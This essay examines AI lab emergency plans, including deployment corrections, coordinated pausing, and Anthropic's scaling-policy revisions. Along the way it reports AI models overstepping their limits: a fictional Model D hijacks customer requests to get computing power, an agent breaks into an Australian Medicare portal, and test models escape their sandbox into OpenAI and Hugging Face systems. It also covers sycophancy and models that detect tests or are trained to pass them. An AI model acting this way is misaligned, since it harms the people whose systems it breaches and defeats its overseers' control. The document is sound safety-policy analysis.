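# Emergency response plans for frontier AI labs: deployment corrections and coordinated pausing

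## What a lab can do when a released model proves dangerous

An emergency response plan for a frontier AI lab sets out what the company will do if a model it has built turns out to be dangerous. It specifies who decides, what they may switch off, whom they must tell, and under what conditions the model can return to service. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models, and people in the field call these companies labs.

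How much a lab can do depends on how it released the model. With API access, customers send requests to a model running on the lab's servers, and the lab can slow, restrict or end that use at any time. With an open-weight model, the lab has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run a copy that the lab cannot recall.

Labs try to catch dangers before release by running dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers what should happen when those tests miss a danger. Much of its advice comes from the way companies handle cyberattacks.

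### Why testing before release misses some dangers

Tests before release can miss dangers, partly because the tests are new and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can check. Some failures appear only once the model is connected to other software or used by people determined to misuse it. A deceptive model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

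A released model can also become more capable without any new training. Researchers can connect it to outside tools, automate the search for better prompts, or wrap it in a program that lets it work through long tasks alone. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour after a long period of safe use. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now work, and an opposition group soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. No evaluation of the model itself would have caught this, because the change was in the hourly limit. The company restores the old limit for several months while it finds the culprits, but exempts customers such as emergency services.

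### Twenty ways to restrict a model

Restoring that limit is a deployment correction, a restriction a developer places on a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty corrections in five groups.

| What the lab restricts | The corrections |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups; keep an allowlist of approved users who retain access when others lose it |
| Frequency of access | Cap the calls the model makes to other programs; cap the prompts it accepts; cap its end users; cap the applications that run on it |
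| Capabilities | Shorten the text it can take into account at once; reset sessions after a set number of exchanges; stop users from retraining it; filter dangerous outputs; train a dangerous capability out; limit how many users one running copy deals with; limit its autonomy |
| Use cases | Prohibit high-stakes applications; offer only narrow, single-purpose versions; cut off tools such as web browsing |
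| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market; cut power to the machines; decommission it and destroy its data; bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

A lab can combine these measures. Output filters suit threats such as pathogen designs, where a single answer could do the damage, while frequency caps suit disinformation, where the damage comes from volume. Having many options makes it easier for a lab to act early. If its only choices are to do nothing or cut off every customer, it will probably wait too long.

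Some of the twenty measures are weaker than they look. The authors admit that one common way of training a capability out, rewarding the model for answers that human raters prefer, steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability. Allowlists are also vulnerable, because attackers can break into approved accounts. In another of their cases, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping its allowlist but withdraws the model from everyone because the same attackers could break into the approved accounts.

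### Who may order a shutdown

The paper's plan has four stages. In the preparation stage, the lab works out which threats it faces, decides what evidence will trigger which correction, and writes down who does what. For biological weapons, for example, the trigger might be proof that someone has used the model to design a new pathogen. The lab would then hold an emergency meeting and decide to restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation.

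Monitoring means repeating the evaluations on the released model, watching its inputs and outputs, and following user complaints and the press. Staff then sort real incidents from false alarms. Execution starts with telling the government and any other labs whose models may share the fault. The team then contains the damage, perhaps by disabling an account, and begins the slower work of repairing the model. In the last stage, recovery, the lab investigates why its earlier checks failed and outside auditors help test the repair, although some models should never be released again.

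O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend a particular division of authority for ordering a shutdown, but they discuss at length how to choose one. Automated systems should act where people would be too slow. For example, a filter has to stop a pathogen design before it leaves the server, since nobody can recall the text afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Automatic limits catch only the failures that someone foresaw, so staff also need the power to act when no limit has tripped.

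Executives need not be the only people who can stop a model. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to halt the work. The paper also cites the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which either the company or an independent safety board could call a pause, but AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its trials. The two examples suggest a sensible policy of letting many people stop a model while making it hard to restart. The plan should also name who decides when the executives can't be reached.

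Customers need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. "Deployment Corrections" recommends that contracts require one wherever a loss of service could hurt people.

### Model D

The paper's most detailed scenario concerns a fictional Model D, which has internet access and has been publicly available through an API for a week. A user gives one running copy the goal of developing a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power for the task, the copy breaks into the channel that carries customers' requests to other copies, replaces some of those requests with pieces of its own problem, and reads the results.

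Between 1 and 2 a.m., the model gives unrelated answers to about 15% of requests. Over the next hour, the share rises to about 30%. Customers can mark an answer as unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the unrelated answers because the rest go to other programs. The lab has set the API to close automatically to everyone except a small allowlist when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory.

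How soon that limit trips, and so how fast the whole response is, depends on whether the lab counts flags against all requests or only against answers that people saw. O'Brien and colleagues don't say which they mean. Suppose that users flag every stray answer they see and that there are no other complaints. If the lab counts flags against all requests, the rate is 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% in the first hour, and it reaches 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% only when almost a third of all answers are stray. If half the users don't flag, the rate peaks at 1.5% and the limit never trips. If the lab counts flags only against answers that people saw, and people see about a tenth of the normal answers too, the rate is about 15% in the first hour and the API closes almost at once.

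The partial shutdown does not fix the problem. Customers on the allowlist still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The night security team notices that all of these answers concern biological data and confirms with a few customers that they sent nothing of the kind. By 5 a.m. the team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team leader consults the written plan and shuts Model D down without further permission, because the risk is high, the problem is large and nobody knows the cause. Tests later show that the model itself hacked the system.

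The lab then keeps Model D offline, cancels its planned retraining, and checks any earlier model for the same behaviour before bringing it back. This complicates the fallback plan, because the most natural substitute is an earlier model, which is also suspect in the worst kind of incident.

The lab also wants its competitors to deny internet access to existing models that took more than 70% of Model D's training compute, and not to release new models above that threshold, until someone has built a test for this kind of deception and power-seeking. It wants every frontier developer to help pay for the test. The scenario leaves open why competitors would agree, which is the question that schemes for coordinated pausing are meant to answer.

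### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

A limit tight enough to catch Model D early would also trigger often when nothing serious was wrong. Staff who get too many false alarms stop treating them as emergencies, and needless shutdowns hurt customers. The proposed solution is to grade the response, with a low bar for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high bar for shutdown, and to keep adjusting the alarms as errors appear. This works for familiar problems but less well for Model D, which the team needed to shut down while still misunderstanding the cause.

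Customers' dependence on a model is a harder problem, and it grows with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that labs will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it, and they accept that in some industries a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths. They propose the backups and contracts already described, but concede that customers may not maintain the backups they have promised.

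A lab that withdraws its model loses sales and may owe refunds. "Deployment Corrections" suggests writing emergency exceptions into any promise of uninterrupted service, so that the lab is not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model early. It also raises the possibility of a mutual insurance pool like the ones shipowners use, with rules against free riding.

The reply about rivals is the least developed. If one lab withdraws its model and a rival does not, the first lab loses customers to the rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest working on this problem through the labs' voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023. They also mention regulation and international agreement. Discussing safety in a forum does not by itself stop customers from switching to a rival, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge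 that the right industry-wide response still has to be worked out.

They concede that nearly all of these corrections are unenforceable for open-weight models, or for a closed model once someone has stolen its weights. They describe a partial remedy in an appendix. Most large deployments run in the data centres of cloud companies, which could detect harmful use of an open model and cut it off. This would not stop someone running a copy on private machines.

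### Three real incidents at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI made a nearly textbook correction to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot. An update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. Staff watched it for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

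In the paper's terms, this was containment followed by remediation, and it went well because OpenAI controlled access and could restore an earlier version it trusted. Even so, OpenAI took about four days after full release to withdraw the update completely. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. The case also supports the claim that testing misses things. The formal evaluations looked good and trial users liked the update. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

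The Medicare breach went much worse, though the harm was small. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", since the data were aggregated statistics and included no individual's medical data.

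The delay angered the government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of old training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

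Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. OpenAI has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. O'Brien and colleagues had put the warning at the start of the execution stage, well before anyone is sure of the cause. They had also advised labs to set up lines of communication with government in advance, for which a public inbox that staff checked once a day was a poor substitute.

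Strictly, though, their plan did not apply. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", so there was no released product to restrict.

The same gap matters far more for the July 2026 incident. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, with weaker safeguards than the customer version has.

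Early warning signs did not reach the right people. In late May, one team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant, and testing resumed. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

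Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused part of its training of new models. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. The version inside the lab can therefore be much more dangerous than the version customers use, so an emergency plan needs to cover models before they are released.

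### Reporting duties and faster shutdowns

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published framework (CalMatters, 2025). Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

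This probably would not have helped Australia. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, but the report would have gone to California. The breach might not have counted as a reportable incident, because legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Individual reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get an anonymised annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

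The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. In the version published in July 2025, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

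These deadlines are for telling the authorities. The most concrete recent proposal for stopping a model comes from OpenAI's account of the July incident. The company is writing clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

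In the Model D case, the half-hour rule would have moved the full shutdown from some time after 5 a.m. to about 3:30. The rule also sets a lower bar for shutdown than O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, since doubt is enough to stop the work. That is easier to accept inside a lab, where a false alarm delays an experiment but doesn't interrupt service to customers.

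## A scheme for rival labs to pause together

The Model D scenario left open why competitors would join one lab in holding back. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme under which several developers stop certain work whenever one developer's model fails a dangerous capability evaluation. An open letter earlier that year had called for a general moratorium on frontier AI development, whereas a pause under this scheme starts only after a failed evaluation and can happen more than once. Alaga and Schuett both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and their paper came out on the same day as "Deployment Corrections".

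### The five steps

1. The lab or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer works out why the model failed and puts safeguards in place, with outside help if it needs it.
5. Work resumes once the developer has met a safety threshold.

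The pause covers four things:

- **Development.** The lab halts training of the failed model, including fine-tuning (further training to adjust its behaviour), and of similar models.
- **Deployment.** It does not release any of them.
- **Access.** It restricts the use of similar models that it has already released.
- **Publication.** It holds back related research, so that others can't quickly build a model with the same capability.

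The other labs do the same with their own similar models. All participants must also agree not to publish the weights of frontier models, because published weights can't be recalled.

A lab could keep training the dangerous model and not release it, so the scheme needs a separate reason to stop training. Alaga and Schuett argue that more training would probably make the model more dangerous, and that staff might use it internally or someone might steal it. They thought most of the risk came after release, but OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which mostly involved an unreleased model, strengthens their case for stopping training too.

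During the pause, the lab isolates the failed model and guards it against theft while investigating the cause of the failure. Confidentiality and antitrust law would probably keep rivals from helping with this. The standard for ending a pause (the safety threshold) may need to be higher than the test result that started it (the danger threshold). The model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed.

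The main benefit would be time for safety researchers to study a real model with a dangerous capability, where much of the earlier work had relied on theory or toy examples. A shared pause would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, since no participant would gain ground while the others wait. Because any lab's failure would stop everyone, each lab would have a reason to share safety methods with its rivals. The authors admit they have no empirical evidence for these benefits.

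### What the experts agreed to

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey to show that experts take the idea seriously. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied, about half of them lab staff. Of the respondents, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and the average rating was 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. Lab staff agreed less strongly, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

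That statement is about a lab stopping because of its own model. The survey included no statement on whether a lab should stop because a rival's model had failed, which is the new and difficult part of the scheme. On the most closely related statements, the experts strongly favoured reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs (1.7), but telling other labs before releasing a powerful model ranked last of all 50 (0.4). Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement overall, and their sample probably favoured experts they already knew of.

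### One failed test under four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. One uses a mutual auditor, a single outside body that tests several developers' models and tells them when to pause and resume.

| Version | Who tests | Who notifies the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The lab, an outside body or both | The lab, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each lab for itself |
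| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The lab whose model failed | The other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Suppose lab A is halfway through training a model when a test shows that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Labs B and C are training models of about the same size, and lab C already sells an earlier version of its model through an API.

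Under voluntary pausing, A ought to stop, but no contract or law obliges it to. The public expects labs to publish test results before they release a model, so if A shelves this one without publishing, B and C may never hear about it. If A does publish, outside researchers can pressure B and C to stop. B might answer that its model has a different design and continue. C might stop for a month and restart once press coverage fades.

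Now suppose the three labs have signed a pausing agreement. An outside auditor runs the test, A has to tell B and C about the failure, and both have to stop training. C also has to restrict its product. If B insists that its model isn't similar enough to count, an independent arbitrator settles the dispute. B can still break the agreement and pay the penalty, because in many countries it is hard to force a company to honor a contract, so the penalty has to exceed what B would earn by carrying on. The three labs decide together when to restart, and B and C will probably want to restart before A is ready, since their own models haven't failed a test.

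A mutual auditor would already have access to all three labs' models. It would tell the labs to stop, check as far as it can that they have, and decide when they may restart. It could also run the same test on B's and C's models, which would be a better guide than their size or design to whether they share the problem. But a lab D that never signed up could keep training.

A law would bind D as well, at least in the country that passed it. Under the law, A reports the failure to a regulator, which alerts the other labs, can investigate and fine them, and decides when work restarts. The paper is unclear about whether the regulator can force the other labs to pause. In its description of the legal version, the regulator asks them to suspend similar work, but in its summary table, the regulator enforces their pause. If the law only lets the regulator ask, pausing would still be voluntary for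 B, C and D.

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last and treat it as a stopgap. They think an agreement would be better but doubt that labs would sign one. For now they favour the mutual auditor, as the best balance between what would do some good and what labs might accept. It may also ease antitrust problems, which they name as a chief obstacle, because rivals wouldn't have to talk directly. Eventually they want a legal requirement, partly because they think a democratic government should be involved in decisions about serious threats to the public. In the meantime, they wanted the Frontier Model Forum to require its members to commit to pausing.

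### Practical objections

The largest gap is that Alaga and Schuett don't define the danger threshold or what makes two models "similar". They say that the threshold should be high and that similarity might depend on design, size, training data or computing power, but they leave the rest to later research. Without a definition, B can always dispute whether a pause applies to it. A compute threshold like the one in the Model D scenario is fairly easy to apply, but it would miss a smaller model that gains the same capability from better tools and would stop larger models that lack that capability.

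Labs might also train their models to pass the tests. The paper's remedies are to keep the test questions private, hide parts of the method, and use long tests in which people take part at several stages. Auditors would also need to check that a lab releases the same model they tested. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 was not the one OpenAI released. These measures make it harder for a lab to cheat, but they are less effective against a deceptive model that can tell when someone is testing it.

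Some labs might want a pause for commercial reasons. A leading lab could fake a failure to delay its competitors, and a lab that is behind could trigger a pause to catch up. In response, Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent testing and whistleblower schemes, because several teams would have to keep quiet about a fake. But transparent testing conflicts with their advice to hide parts of the tests from labs that might train for them. A mutual auditor could ease the conflict by keeping the test questions from the labs while letting outside experts check its work.

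Progress may jump when a pause ends, because labs that can't train large models could spend the time improving their methods on small ones, then apply all the improvements at once. The paper proposes that the pause slow capabilities research as well as deployment. But elsewhere it firmly recommends only that labs stop publishing related research, and is more tentative about whether they should stop doing it. The scheme would need a firmer rule on doing the research to meet this objection.

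Safety research can make a model more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce. Their scheme would also need an exemption for safety work, because the pause covers fine-tuning of the failed model and fine-tuning is one of the ways they propose to make it safer.

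A mutual auditor would have great power over the labs. A pause could cost a lab billions of dollars in revenue, and the decision to call one may rest partly on the auditor's judgement. The paper suggests that labs might accept this if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective enough and their main competitors take part, but it concedes that even these conditions may not be enough. Several auditors could share the work, but labs could then look for a lenient one, and auditors using different tests would struggle to agree on what counts as a failure.

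### Whether China would catch up

A pause among American labs would not bind Chinese ones, which could use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett (2023) thought this worry was overblown, partly because they expected any pause to be too short for China to catch up in a meaningful way. The American lead is now short enough to make that doubtful. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, compared with 177 days for the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap between open and closed models of about four months.

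A pause of a few weeks would leave most of that lead intact. A three-month pause could erase it if Chinese labs kept their pace, although these comparisons leave out American labs' unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the size of the US lead limits any slowdown.

The paper also relied on US export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to get the chips they need to train frontier models. This still holds in part. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the controls constrained Chinese frontier development but did not end it.

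The paper's other argument was that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models, especially language models, because they feared repercussions from the Communist Party. This argument has not held up well. On the benchmarks in *The ATOM Report* (2026), the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and have led since.

Open-weight models cause a further problem for the scheme, whichever country they come from. If A, B and C all stop because of a dangerous capability, someone else may publish a model with the same capability a few months later. Average benchmark scores are only a rough guide to when that would happen. A pause could still give governments and companies time to prepare, but a year-long pause might well continue after it had stopped being useful.

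### The pause in cryptography research

The nearest real parallel to coordinated pausing came in late 2026 and concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

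The statement announced no pause, and in it the companies cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that both companies had paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. Reuters, in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), reported that Google had paused too, and one of its sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every lab had complied.

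The episode clearly includes the first of the five steps, since the labs found the danger by testing models before release. It also includes part of the individual pause. The labs stopped one line of research and withheld related results, and Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. But the reported pause covers cryptography research, not the training of similar models.

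The third step, in which other labs learn of a failure and also stop, is harder to find. The labs reported to the government, and the NSA asked them to pause. The NSA's role was close to the regulator's in the legal version, but without a public law behind it. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. All three labs had also told the government about their own fast progress, so their pauses don't show that a lab would stop solely because a rival's model had failed a test.

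The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the vulnerable cryptography, so removing them means replacing it. Making the models safer would not help. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA, backed by eight technology companies, called for faster upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

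Resumption is the step most clearly missing. No one has announced a safety threshold or said who will decide when the research can restart. Geo News reports that the NSA has shown the labs proposed rules, which include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and may give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

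Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to make these decisions. Others involved are frustrated, and one of the Reuters sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put China only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones can't.

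## What the labs have promised about pausing, and what they did

Before the NSA asked anyone to stop, several labs had promised to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic made the firmest promise. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework (a company's public policy on which capabilities require which safeguards). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026 but still chose to delay training a new model that November.

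### The 2023 pledge

The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3, for instance, mainly guards against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Some readers thought the "and/or" let Anthropic keep training a model as long as it held back the release, while others replied that the policy set separate conditions for training and for release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic describing an implicit requirement to pause training temporarily, which favours the stricter reading.

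In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place that month, but it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That may be right, but the revision shows that a lab can keep such a promise partly by changing its requirements.

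Anthropic had promised to meet standards for the most dangerous models before anyone had written them. It had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic (2026) explained the change on 24 February, when it released version 3.0. It said its tests had turned out to be poor at showing when a model crosses a capability threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its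 own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by writing easy standards for the higher levels, and it said that this would have defeated the purpose.

Anthropic warned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

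The argument holds only if the lab that pauses is safer than the labs that don't. Every lab can believe this about itself, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument is also weaker against a short pause than a long one, because a lab that has fallen a month behind still has very capable models to study.

### Whether the pledge ever bound Anthropic

Critics answered that a promise to stop matters only when stopping puts a lab at a disadvantage, and that competition creates that disadvantage. They argued that the pledge had never bound Anthropic if the company could drop it because rivals were pressing ahead.

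*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, defended it, replying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

This answers the charge of bad faith better than it answers the critics' main point. A competitor-contingent commitment binds a company only if its rivals meet the same standard. The defender says the 2023 pledge was close to one all along, and that people who read it as unconditional missed the warning. They had some reason to read it that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader granted that an early description of such commitments did not mention a lab pausing on its own, but thought it strange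 to read an exception for rivals into a plain statement that a lab would delay.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, also raises the question of whether Anthropic benefited from people who believed the promise. It probably did, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, though he doesn't say how many had the pledge in mind.

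### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will pursue its own plans through a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October.

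Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It may argue that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the usual approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

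The Trust can also require an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report. Otherwise, outside review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments unless the review is private, but they can't stop a model. The mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed would have had that power.

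Anthropic has already tried outside review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

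### What would make Anthropic delay now

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, they apply to what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model could do that in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
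- AI capabilities could start improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seem likely to speed up further.

The doubling is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose extra computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in July that the doubling must show up in overall progress, so AI help that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count.

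Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, its duty depends on its rivals.

| Where the rivals stand | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay development and deployment until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
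| Some are close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that they have all contained the risk | No promise to delay |

If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The last row of the table describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most valuable and hardest to keep. Even with a four-month lead over a careless rival, Anthropic would have to pause only until the rival had nearly caught up, whether or not the danger had decreased. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the pause would continue until the model met a safety threshold.

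Appendix A also covers only automated AI research, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon would not trigger it. For that danger, Anthropic has promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

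### An offer to pause together

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that build their own successors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

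Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a plan that would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The plan was loosely modeled on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The magazine found the proposal short on specifics. A working agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Alaga and Schuett had needed four versions of their scheme to cover the possible answers to who decides.

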